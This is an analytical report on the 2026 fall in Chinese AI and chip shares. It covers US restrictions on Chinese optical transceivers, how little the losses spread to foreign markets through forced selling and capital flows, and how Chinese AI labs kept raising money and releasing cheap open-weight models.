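Cignal AI estimates that over 60% of Innolight's business is with the American hyperscalers, which comes to roughly US$1.6 billion in a single quarter. Investors therefore had good reason to sell Innolight's shares when they doubted that the hyperscalers would keep spending, and they did sell. Innolight's and Eoptolink's shares had each lost about 60% by late October.

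The fall in Chinese transceiver makers' shares has no comparable effect on American companies. Innolight can use the money Microsoft pays it for transceivers to make more of them, whether its shares trade at the June price or at 40% of it. A drop in Innolight's sales would affect American companies, because Chinese manufacturers buy signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell and lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. But if sales dropped because American hyperscalers were spending less on transceivers, these suppliers would also lose orders from the hyperscalers' other transceiver makers.

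### The American restrictions

American officials have been working on several measures against Chinese equipment, and news reports and investors often confused one measure with another. By mid-November, none had stopped Innolight or Eoptolink from selling to commercial data centres in the United States.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule on components | New devices containing key hardware from companies the FCC has listed as security risks, such as Huawei and ZTE | In force since 13 October; does not list Innolight or Eoptolink |
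| FCC import ban | New models of Chinese optical transceivers | Draft; not issued by 17 November |
| Senate bill S.5548 | Innolight and Eoptolink transceivers in national security systems | Introduced in late September; not law |
| FCC decision on laboratories | Chinese laboratories that test equipment for the American market | The FCC voted for it on 29 October |

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security and refuses to authorise anything on it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), models that already have an authorisation may still enter the country, but any new model or variant needs its own. The FCC used to list particular companies but has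 recently begun to list whole categories of foreign products, with exemptions for producers that apply and qualify.

The rule that took effect in October extends this system from finished devices to some of the parts inside them, but only for new applications. The FCC approved it in July, according to TechNews 科技新報's *美 FCC 通過新規，禁售涉國安風險中國製關鍵硬體* (2026). 财联社's *光模块、PCB接连被传限制，海外政策扰动被放大，多方解读来了* (2026) reported that Chinese transceivers were still not on the Covered List as a category on 8 October.

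The import ban is the measure that could seriously damage Innolight. Reuters reported on 4 August that the FCC was drafting it and hoped to finish within the year. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) expected the FCC to use the Covered List to impose it. Even a ban limited to new models could be severe, because Cignal AI points out that manufacturers keep revising their products and that even a cheaper version of an existing transceiver would probably count as new. The ban would also shut Innolight out of the next generation of transceivers, which should enter production in 2028.

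The effect of an FCC ban would depend largely on how the FCC defines "Chinese". Innolight and other manufacturers have been adding factories in Southeast Asia, and by 2025 Innolight's plants outside China could supply the American market on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*. Innolight could therefore avoid a ban on products made in China fairly easily, but a ban on the company itself would also cover what it makes in Thailand.

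*Small Agency, Big Reach* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a Chinese institute's explanation of why the FCC is in charge. According to the institute, Commerce Department restrictions had nearly wrecked trade talks with Beijing, while the FCC can restrict a category of foreign products without naming China and then exempt the suppliers America needs. If the institute is right, the final ban may well contain large exceptions.

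American companies, including Microsoft, have lobbied hard against the ban. Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and the network-equipment maker Cisco met White House officials together. Executives told the officials that switching suppliers could take up to ten years, according to 金融界's summary of a Reuters report on 17 November. Three people familiar with the matter said the administration was going ahead anyway.

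### Who would gain from a ban

On 4 August American investors bought shares in companies they expected to gain from a proposed US ban on Chinese technology. Applied Optoelectronics rose 16%, Coherent 13%, Lumentum 11% and Corning 8%, according to *Optical component stocks rally on proposed U.S. ban on Chinese tech* (2026). Shares in Innolight, a Chinese optics maker, fell by as much as 16% the next day, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. Innolight told Chinese media that the FCC had issued no document proposing such a ban, according to TechNode.

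The rally looks optimistic. Applied Optoelectronics sold US$81 million of data-centre components in the first quarter, about 3% of what Innolight sold. Cignal AI doubts that anyone would benefit in the short term. The American companies dominate lasers and chips, the most profitable part of the business, and would lose Chinese customers for them. They also lack the factories to assemble enough transceivers themselves. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet could take over some of the work, but they would need years to expand and some confidence that the US government would not reverse its policy.

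A U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers would hurt the hyperscalers, which would pay more for transceivers and wait longer for them. 观察者网 quotes an industry lawyer's warning that AI chips they had already bought might sit idle. In Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, two large equipment suppliers said a ban could completely derail American data-centre construction. Both have a strong interest in stopping the ban, so their warnings are probably somewhat exaggerated, but Cignal AI, which has less at stake, also expected construction to slow.

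A strict ban could therefore make AI shares fall in both China and the United States. Innolight would lose its best customers, and Nvidia might sell fewer chips if its customers could not connect them. The American decision would be the cause of both falls, even though they would look like spillover.

So far only Chinese companies have suffered much. Innolight, Eoptolink and a smaller supplier, TFC, lost more than 170 billion yuan (about US$25 billion) in market value on 28 September, the first trading day after the Senate bill became known in China, according to 虎嗅网's *1700亿市值蒸发* (2026). The article attributes the losses to nervous investors taking profits. The bill covers a tiny part of the market, exempts commercial clouds and would take effect five years after becoming law. Optical shares fell again on 8 October on reports that the FCC might restrict Chinese transceivers.

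The threat of a ban made the fall in Chinese stocks worse but did not start it. The STAR50 had already been falling for five weeks when Reuters reported the FCC's draft.

### China's own export curbs

Reuters listed "curbs on Chinese exports" among the worries behind the crash. The traders who spoke to Reuters probably meant foreign bans on Chinese equipment, the only curbs its analysis discusses. The phrase could also mean Chinese restrictions on what the country's own companies may sell abroad, and the online edition of The Straits Times links it to a story about Chinese plans for AI export curbs to "exert control over key tech".

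The two kinds of curbs would affect foreign companies differently. China already requires licences to export some AI technology, including recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, which it added to its control list in 2020. If it required licences for more AI products, Chinese AI companies could lose foreign sales and their shares could fall, while foreign competitors would have a better chance of winning those sales. An American ban on transceivers would instead hurt American customers who have no other supplier.

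Chinese controls on materials could do much more harm abroad. The lasers in fast transceivers need indium phosphide, of which China is an important supplier, and other parts need rare earths. China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, and its embassy in Washington has threatened to respond to any measure that seriously damages China's interests. Cignal AI thinks such controls could choke off production of key components, including those that Lumentum and Coherent make outside China. That would hurt almost everyone who builds AI data centres, but China could impose the controls just as easily if its AI stocks had not crashed.

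## How far did investors carry the losses across borders?

Investors seem to have carried very little of the Chinese loss abroad. Foreigners owned only a small part of the shares that crashed, and the mainland savers who owned most of them had few foreign shares to sell. Foreign investors withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan (US$13.5 billion) from mainland shares between July and September, less than 3% of the US$480 billion that the STAR50's companies lost by late October.

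Investors who own shares in two markets can link them even when the companies in those markets do no business with each other.

### How a loss in one market forces sales in another

A fund that loses money on Chinese shares may have to sell other shares because its clients want their money back, its lenders demand more collateral, or its own rules require it to hold fewer risky assets when prices swing. The manager tends to sell whatever sells easily, which may be shares in a market that has not fallen.

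Borrowing makes forced sales much larger. Suppose a hedge fund has US$100 million from its clients and US$100 million from a lender, who lets it own at most two dollars of shares for each dollar of its clients' money. It holds US$40 million of Chinese chip shares and US$160 million of Korean and American ones. If the Chinese shares fall 40%, the fund loses US$16 million, which leaves US$84 million of its clients' money. That supports only US$168 million of shares, but the fund still has US$184 million, so it must sell US$16 million. If it sells only Korean and American shares, its sales there equal its entire loss on the Chinese shares.

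The general rule for such a fund is:

forced sales = loss × (leverage − 1)

Leverage here means the fund's total assets divided by its clients' money. At a leverage of three, the same loss would force the fund to sell US$32 million. A fund that has borrowed nothing has a leverage of one and has to sell only if its clients leave or its risk limits require it.

During the mainland crash of July 2015, about half of the mainland's listed companies had suspended trading in their shares, and investors who could not sell those shares sold Hong Kong ones instead. The Hang Seng index fell almost 6% on 8 July. Mainland shares were easier to sell in 2026, when investors traded 1.3 trillion yuan of them even on a quiet day in late November. Funds that wanted to own less of China could therefore usually sell their mainland shares.

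### Who owned Chinese AI shares

In September 2025, China's securities regulator put foreign holdings of A-shares at 3.4 trillion yuan, or between 3% and 4% of a market worth a little over 100 trillion yuan.

If foreign investors owned 4% of the STAR50's companies in 2026, their share of the US$480 billion loss was about US$19 billion. If they owned twice that much and had bought all of it at a leverage of two, they would have had to sell US$38 billion of shares, spread over four months and many markets. That is less than 0.1% of the value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100, which were worth roughly US$45 trillion in early November, judging from their losses on the 5th. Actual forced sales were probably far lower, because many of the foreign owners are pension funds, state funds and index funds that borrow little or nothing.

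Some foreign institutions buy A-shares directly under a Chinese licence, as "qualified foreign institutional investors" (QFIIs). Their disclosed holdings were worth 270.7 billion yuan at the end of September, 80% more than a year before, according to *QFII三季度末持股市值超2700亿元* (方, 2026). The figure counts only companies in which a QFII is one of the ten largest holders of tradable shares. *QFII三季度持仓市值同比增近八成 偏爱AI硬件等科创领域* (每经网, 2026) reports that electronics companies made up 30.9% of the total and banks 30.0%.

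Gains on bank shares offset some of these investors' losses. Their largest holding, Bank of Ningbo, gained 7.6 billion yuan in value over the third quarter without their buying more shares, implying a price rise of about 19%. Their largest new holding, at 16.3 billion yuan, was the memory-chip maker CXMT, the most prominent chip stock. CXMT then lost more than a quarter of its value in about a month. If they kept all their shares, they would have lost a little over 4 billion yuan in October, less than they had gained on Bank of Ningbo over the summer.

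Goldman Sachs International and BNP Paribas were among CXMT's ten largest holders. Investment banks often hold A-shares for hedge funds, which borrow, so some of these holdings could have led to forced sales.

Many other foreigners own Chinese shares through funds that follow the MSCI Emerging Markets index. China made up a little over a quarter of that index at the end of 2025, mostly through companies listed in Hong Kong or New York. MSCI counts A-shares at a fifth of the value that foreigners could buy, so they came to roughly 5% of the index. Chip and AI hardware companies were only part of that 5%. Korea had a much larger weight than A-shares, and it grew as the Kospi more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

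An emerging-market fund with 2% of its money in mainland technology shares and 20% in Korean shares would lose 0.8% of its value on the Chinese shares and 8% on the Korean ones if both fell by 40%. If its clients then withdrew money and the fund sold shares in Taiwan or India to pay them, the Korean losses would be the main reason.

Foreigners had much more money in Tencent and Alibaba, which had already lost US$337 billion in market value by the end of June. If losses on Chinese technology shares forced funds to sell AI shares in other countries, the effect should have been strongest in the months leading up to then. But Korean AI shares boomed during that time. Eager buyers may have hidden some forced selling, but there cannot have been enough of it to matter much.

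### Why mainland investors had little to sell abroad

Mainland Chinese investors bore most of the losses, and capital controls limit what they can own abroad. Each resident may buy up to US$50,000 of foreign currency a year but may not use it to buy foreign shares. Savers who want foreign shares mostly buy into funds that have a government quota for investing abroad. These quotas totalled about US$171 billion in mid-2025, and they also cover bonds and Hong Kong shares.

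Small investors in Shanghai who got margin calls on Moore Threads in July therefore usually had no Nvidia shares to sell. If mainland savers had withdrawn a tenth of the most they could hold under the quotas, the funds would have had to sell about US$17 billion of foreign assets. Some wealthy people get round the controls through accounts in Hong Kong or Singapore, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

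Hong Kong is the main exception, because mainlanders can buy shares there through Stock Connect. A mainland fund that loses money on chip shares in Shanghai can sell Tencent in Hong Kong to pay its clients. But it cannot use Stock Connect to move the proceeds to New York, because the money has to return to the mainland.

Mainland funds had fewer Hong Kong shares that they could be forced to sell than before. *Chinese funds pivot to tech as they cut Hong Kong stock holdings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they had cut Hong Kong shares to 23.3% of their holdings in the second quarter, the lowest level in two years, although mainland money as a whole was still flowing strongly into Hong Kong. The funds had moved towards mainland technology shares just before those shares peaked, which increased their losses at home.

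There was no visible rush of money out of China. Xinhua's *China's cross-border capital inflows ease to 40.7 bln USD in September* (2026), citing the foreign exchange regulator, reports that Chinese companies and individuals brought in US$40.7 billion more from abroad in September than they sent out. This net inflow was 35% smaller than August's. Much of it came from export earnings, so it is weak evidence about share trading. The regulator mentioned rising Chinese investment in foreign businesses and loans to foreign subsidiaries, but did not mention purchases of foreign shares. Many frustrated investors moved into defensive assets, according to The Straits Times, and others on the mainland were looking at different industries or waiting for lower prices.

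In financial crises, people who lose money in one country usually sell what they own in others. This is much less likely when the losses begin in Shanghai, because the main effect of China's capital controls is to block such forced selling by Chinese investors. The controls cannot stop investors in New York from treating the crash as a warning about their own holdings.

### The money that left mainland shares

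Foreigners who use Stock Connect can sell their A-shares and take the money home. The exchanges stopped publishing daily net purchases by foreigners in August 2024, so analysts now estimate the flows from changes in holdings. The table gives the estimates that 中财网 published for July to September 2026, with approximate dollar values.

| Foreign investors | Mainland A-shares | Hong Kong shares |
|---|---|---|
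| All | −90.2 billion yuan (−US$13.5 billion) | −HK$4.7 billion (−US$0.6 billion) |
| Long-term | −86.9 billion yuan (−US$13 billion) | +HK$86.1 billion (+US$11 billion) |
| Short-term | −11.2 billion yuan (−US$1.7 billion) | not given |

The long-term and short-term figures for A-shares add up to about 8 billion yuan more than the total, perhaps because the estimates leave some buyers out of both groups. Either way, long-term investors did most of the selling. Hedge funds, which are the most likely to face margin calls, mostly count as short-term investors, who withdrew only US$1.7 billion.

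The outflow reversed more than half of what foreigners had put in between April and June, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value*. The inflow was therefore less than about 180 billion yuan, and foreigners were still net buyers of A-shares over the two quarters combined. They cut their holdings of electronics, telecoms and power-equipment companies and bought banks, insurers, brokers and drug makers.

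This outflow and the US$480 billion loss measure different things. Share prices can fall without any money leaving the market, since every share sold is bought by someone else. Because the latest price is used to value all the shares, a small amount of selling can wipe out a large amount of market value. The outflow also covers all A-shares and ends in September, while the loss covers only the STAR50 and runs to late October.

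The foreign outflow is better compared with the change in mainland investors' borrowing, which is also an amount of money. Mainland investors reduced their margin debt by 620 billion yuan between late June and late October, almost seven times the foreign outflow. Foreigners played a minor part in the sell-off. Their net sales for the whole quarter were about 7% of the market's turnover on one quiet day in November.

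Foreign investors also still held Chinese shares. HSBC found that by late October Asia funds had been selling them for three months but were still "overweight", meaning that Chinese shares made up a larger share of their portfolios than of their benchmark indexes. This leaves room for further selling. But a fund forced by clients or lenders to raise cash would probably have sold those extra holdings early, so the finding fits an orderly reduction better than a panic.

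In mid-July, HSBC Jintrust and UBS expected foreign investors' growing interest in China to help Chinese AI shares recover, as Zhang reported. Foreigners withdrew money instead. Brokers attributed the withdrawals to expectations about global interest rates and a lower appetite for risk, and said foreigners still believed in the industry. Their optimism about the industry deserves some doubt because brokers earn commissions when people buy shares, but their explanation for the selling fits the rise in American bond yields at the time. If that explanation is right, foreign investors carried a global shock into China and made the Chinese fall slightly worse.

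### Where the money went

Much of the money that foreign investors took out of mainland Chinese shares may have gone no further than Hong Kong. In the third quarter, long-term foreign investors withdrew about US$13 billion from mainland shares and put about US$11 billion into Hong Kong shares, including those of AI hardware makers. Nobody can tell from these totals whether the same funds made both trades, but the amounts are close. By switching to Hong Kong, a fund could buy Chinese technology shares at lower prices without reducing its exposure to China.

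Other foreign investors sold about as much in Hong Kong as the long-term investors bought, so foreign money in the two markets together fell by about US$14 billion.

International Business Times reported that investors in Hong Kong switched from AI hardware shares to Chinese internet platforms on 5 November. Worries about American data centres brought money to companies such as Tencent and Alibaba that day. These investors were treating Chinese platforms as safer than AI hardware shares. This is the reverse of a Chinese crash leading investors to sell AI shares elsewhere. The rally was brief, and technology shares were among the weakest in Hong Kong the next day.

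Lower valuations gave investors leaving Shanghai a reason to consider Korea or the United States. In mid-October the STAR50 traded at more than 40 times forecast profits, against about 21 times for the Nasdaq 100 and less than five times for the Kospi. But by then foreigners were leaving Korea too, selling 3.6 trillion won of Korean shares on 15 October. That was very roughly US$2.5 billion, or nearly a fifth of what they had taken out of mainland China in three months. This looks more like a general retreat from AI hardware than a move from Chinese to Korean chipmakers. No comparable figures show whether investors who sold in Shanghai bought in Taiwan.

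Some of the money probably reached American AI shares, which rose strongly between late July and early October, but it was too little to explain the rise. Even if foreigners had put the whole US$13.5 billion into the Nasdaq 100, and every dollar had raised the companies' market value by ten dollars, the index would have gained about 0.3%, compared with its actual gain of 15%.

### Where central banks and the IMF saw the danger

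The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world's financial system, published its *Global Financial Stability Report* on 13 October, when the STAR50 had already lost almost 40%. IMF economists Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarised the main dangers in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* without mentioning China. They feared that disappointing AI profits could set off a fall in AI shares, and that debt would make it worse.

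They were particularly worried about "circular financing", in which an AI company invests in or lends to another company that promises to buy its products. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. They involved about US$300 billion in share purchases and US$650 billion in debt, in return for promises of US$1.4 trillion in future revenue. If the customer runs into trouble, the supplier loses both expected sales and part of its investment. The best-known deals are between American companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI.

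The IMF also said forced selling could spread the damage. Pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers and own more assets that are hard to sell, so they may all need to sell at once. A fall in AI shares could reach markets worldwide through financing deals between companies and investors' holdings, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026).

The European Central Bank (ECB) placed the risk more explicitly in the United States. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes its November warning about "extreme market concentration in U.S. technology and AI-related firms". The ECB thought disappointing news about AI could spread losses to other countries and kinds of assets. It did not consider euro-area banks heavily exposed to AI shares themselves, but they have close ties to investment funds and other firms that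 are. It also thought competition from cheaper AI models might bring down share prices, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Many cheap models are Chinese, but they would put pressure on American companies whatever happened to share prices in Shanghai.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) came out on 26 November, the day ChiNext hit its low for the year. Its summary discusses AI financing, the war in the Middle East and government debt, but does not mention the Chinese crash. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than US$305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and put their debts and other commitments at more than US$4 trillion. Pension funds, insurers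 and banks in many countries can own these bonds, so trouble at an American cloud company would affect British savers far more directly than trouble at MetaX.

The Bank of England and the ECB understandably had other priorities, because their job is to protect British and euro-area finance and European institutions own few A-shares. The IMF monitors the whole world, including China, so its choice of risks is better evidence of how little danger economists thought the Chinese crash posed to other markets.

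The Bank of England found forced selling in the autumn. It had warned in July that investors were using much more borrowed money to buy shares, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site. By November some hedge funds were selling to reduce their debts, and their sales had made recent market moves larger. The Bank thought a worse shock could make investors who lose money on shares sell government bonds as well. But little of the damage had yet spread from one market to another, even after a week in which the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than US$4 trillion, over eight times the STAR50's loss in four months.

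## Did the fall help or hurt foreign competitors of Chinese AI companies?

The fall in Chinese AI shares seems to have made little difference to foreign competitors of Chinese AI developers. Chinese developers kept raising large sums and releasing cheap models while the STAR50 fell. By November, the big Chinese platforms were complaining about export controls on advanced chips, not about a lack of investors.

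In principle, the fall could help or hurt foreign competitors. A company in financial trouble may have to raise prices or spend less on new products, which helps its rivals. But its trouble may also be a sign that the whole industry earns less than investors had hoped, and then shares in its rivals fall too. American developers should gain if Chinese shares fell because customers were choosing American models, but lose if they fell because nobody can sell AI at a profit. If interest rates were to blame, investors can learn little about competition from the fall.

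The STAR50 is also a poor measure of how Chinese AI model developers are doing. Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance had no listed shares when the STAR50 crashed. The crash could affect American rivals mainly by leaving these Chinese developers with less money.

### Two Chinese successes that hurt American shares

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with the best American ones at a fraction of the cost (Gonzalez 2026, *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*). On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, American companies had ordered too many. The Nasdaq had recovered its losses by mid-February, but Nvidia took until June, partly because of the tariff scare in April. The American cloud companies kept increasing their spending on data centres,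 so the fear proved wrong for at least the next year.

The market reacted similarly in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba released Qwen 3.8. K3 came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its debut triggered a sell-off in technology shares, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Global technology shares fell 4.4% around K3's release, slightly more than after R1, though other bad news came out then too.

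*How China is bursting the AI bubble* (Buchmann, 2026) explains how a cheap Chinese model could hurt more than its direct competitors. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon are building data centres largely to meet the expected needs of OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two lose customers to Chinese models, they may be unable to pay for the computing power, and the cloud companies would then buy fewer chips.

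But Chinese models also need computing power. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that demand for K3 strained Moonshot's capacity, and that the company was discussing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host the model and share the revenue. American cloud companies could earn money from a successful Chinese model, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to compete with it.

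The damage in July did not last. Moonshot made K3 available for anyone to download on 27 July, and two days later the Nasdaq 100 began to recover, reaching a record in October.

Relief at Chinese weakness might explain a little of that recovery, but American investors had little reason to think Chinese developers were becoming weaker competitors, because the news about them was mostly good. Anthropic's share price cannot show whether investors were relieved, because its shares only began trading in late November.

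### Free models and the price of using them

K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its trained parameters and run it. According to a Financial Times argument reported by Schwartz, Western companies mostly charge for access to models they keep to themselves, while Chinese labs are more willing to give the model away and charge for the processing power needed to run it. The result is fierce price competition on both sides of the Pacific, which raises doubts about whether revenue can pay for ever more powerful models.

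Once a model is free to download, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it. These companies undercut one another until the price is little more than the cost of computing. The lab that trained the model has to compete with them while also recovering its training costs. OpenAI and Anthropic can charge more, but only as much as customers think their better models are worth.

Alibaba's accounts for July to September fit this description. Its cloud business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, while the division that develops its models and AI apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The loss includes the cost of running a consumer chatbot, so free models account for only part of it.

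List prices from November 2025 show how large the gap between Chinese and American models could be. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic charged US$15 per million tokens written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Moonshot charged US$2.50 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). For a programming job in which the model writes 200,000 tokens, that comes to US$3.00 with Claude and US$0.50 with Kimi. (Both companies also charge for the text a model reads, at lower rates.)

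Customers may still prefer the more expensive model. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude gets a job right 90% of the time and Kimi 60%, and that each failure takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, worth US$10. Repeating the job until it succeeds then costs about US$4.40 on average with Claude and US$7.50 with Kimi. If a computer can check the result at no cost, the averages fall to US$3.33 with Claude and US$0.83 with Kimi. Chinese models therefore put the most pressure on American prices in work where mistakes cost little.

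Newer models have replaced both of these, and the price gap may have narrowed. Moonshot raised its prices with each better model, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*. By mid-June its revenue had reached a yearly rate of US$300 million, more than 70% of it from developers who pay to use its models in their own software. So a lab can give its model away and still have paying customers, although US$300 million is very little for a company that investors were about to value at more than US$30 billion.

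If the Financial Times is right, price competition lowers the profits investors can expect in both countries, so it is a cause shared by both markets rather than spillover from one to the other. The crash itself matters to American developers only if it changes how hard Chinese labs can compete.

### Funding for the Chinese labs

Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had a market value of about US$80 billion in early June (Dina, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, 2026). By early September it had fallen 18%, to US$66 billion. On 16 November the two listed labs both fell during trading, MiniMax by more than 13% and Zhipu by more than 10% (东方财富网, *港股大模型概念股走低 MINIMAX跌超13%*, 2026). On the morning of 24 November Zhipu rose 15% and then lost the entire gain, trading at HK$329.40 (每日经济新闻, *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%*, 2026). The next day it fell more than 11% (Securities Times, in 东方财富网, *港股大模型股震荡走低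 智谱跌超11%*, 2026).

These falls made it more expensive for Zhipu to raise money, but it still tried. In September it launched a US$5 billion sale of shares and convertible bonds (loans that lenders can exchange for shares), according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). That was 7.6% of its market value, but would have been 6.3% at the June share price. Another sale after November's losses would have diluted existing shareholders more.

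Private investors became more willing to fund Chinese AI companies as the STAR50 fell. In July, the worst month for mainland technology shares, Moonshot raised US$3.5 billion at a valuation of US$35 billion, after hoping for US$1 billion to US$2 billion. (The US$45.2 billion in the headline about this round is actually in Singapore dollars.) It immediately sought more at a valuation of US$50 billion. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) notes that investors were paying these prices even though open-weight AI was losing money.

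DeepSeek did even better in October, when the STAR50 was already down about 40%. It set out to raise 50 billion yuan, doubled the target, and raised about 105.5 billion (US$15.7 billion), according to press reports cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The round valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan including the new money, or about US$76 billion without it. In June DeepSeek had sought a valuation of US$59 billion.

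Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL were the largest investors in the DeepSeek round, each contributing almost a tenth of the money, followed by China Mobile and an entity under CITIC Securities. Many of the other investors were phone makers, carmakers and internet companies that could pay out of their profits and may want to use DeepSeek's models themselves. The small savers who lost money in Shanghai did not take part in the round.

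Private valuations are weak evidence of what investors in general think of a company, because only the keenest investors take part in a funding round. But a round still provides cash, which DeepSeek needs. It plans to spend the money on computing power, training and staff, and is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

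Even so, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". The US$15.7 billion DeepSeek raised is less than 2% of the US$900.9 billion in spending commitments that worried Anthropic's shareholders in November. Chinese labs were already much poorer than American ones before the crash.

The crash could still hurt Chinese AI companies later. Investors who buy into a private company usually expect to sell their shares after it lists, and a weak stock market makes that harder. Moonshot filed in September to raise US$3 billion in Hong Kong. It was also considering a Shanghai listing, because it needed cash and many other companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026). If both markets stay weak through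 2027, Moonshot may have to raise its prices or train smaller models, which would help American developers.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

China's big internet platforms pay for much of the country's AI development, through their own data centres and their investments in labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Their capital spending rose sharply in 2026.

| Company | Spending | Compared with a year earlier | Plans |
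|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan (US$7.5 billion), July to September | up 60% | May cut its long-term targets |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan (US$12.2 billion), July to September | up 527% | Near the peak through 2027 |
| ByteDance | Up to US$70 billion in 2026 (under discussion) | more than double | Possibly US$100 billion in 2027 |

Alibaba spent a quarter less than in the previous three months, but over the six months it spent 118 billion yuan, almost as much as its original three-year plan had set aside per year. Stan puts the Chinese technology giants' AI spending at US$139 billion, about twice the earlier level, and the labs' earnings at less than 8% of that spending. According to *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026), America's four largest cloud companies were expected to spend about US$725 billion in 2026, so the Chinese total is roughly a fifth of theirs.

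Much of the spending between July and September paid for orders that the companies had placed before the crash. Tencent's figure was also unusually high because it had prepaid suppliers under long-term contracts, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). The managers' statements about next year are therefore better evidence, and they made them in November, when they knew how far share prices had fallen. Tencent planned to keep spending at about the same level.

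Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its overall investment. This is the clearest sign of Chinese companies pulling back, but he blamed changing government policies on computing power, including new export controls, and did not mention the stock market. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, similarly said that restrictions on advanced chips had reduced the computing power Chinese companies could buy or rent abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result.

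Executives may prefer to blame foreign governments for a cut that shareholders want anyway, and Alibaba has less cash to spare than before. From July to September, it spent 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in. But it still had 487.9 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Alibaba*, enough to cover 14 more such quarters. In August, while the Chinese market was falling, it also sold HK$80 billion (about US$10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI.

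Banks were also keen to lend. ByteDance asked for US$20 billion and got US$29.6 billion in September, at 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark dollar rate, compared with 0.85 on its previous foreign loan. AI spending reduced its profits in the first half of the year, but its profit margin was still almost 17%. Lenders were relying on income from its video apps, Douyin and TikTok.

### What the labs released in the autumn

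Moonshot kept giving its models away, although a lab that is running out of money might stop because free copies take customers from its paid service. In July it had offered K3 first and the download soon afterwards. It did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing the model on 23 October, days before Reuters declared the bubble burst, and publishing the weights on 4 November. A month later, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

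Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data for safety reasons, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

Alibaba did not release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported the launch in mid-November, in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), but 饶 dates the model to September, so there may have been an earlier preview. The weights of Qwen 3.8 were open in July, but Alibaba had also withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship. It has long given away some models and sold access to others, so the crash is not needed to explain why it withheld Qwen4-Max.

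There is no sign that the crash changed what Chinese labs charge, either. Moonshot's prices were already rising in June, when Chinese AI shares were still booming, so a further increase in the autumn would not by itself suggest that the company was short of money.

If Chinese labs stopped releasing open-weight models, the pressure on American developers' prices would ease only as the existing models became outdated. Companies that have already downloaded K3 and K3.1 Pro can keep using them, and cloud providers can keep selling access to them.

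### Would a Chinese crash favour America?

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, considered the opposite case and argued that China could gain in the long run if American AI shares collapsed. American companies, short of money, would raise prices and turn to wealthy customers and military contracts. Chinese companies would then sell cheap models to everyone else, especially in developing countries. Customers who had built their systems around those models would find it expensive to switch.

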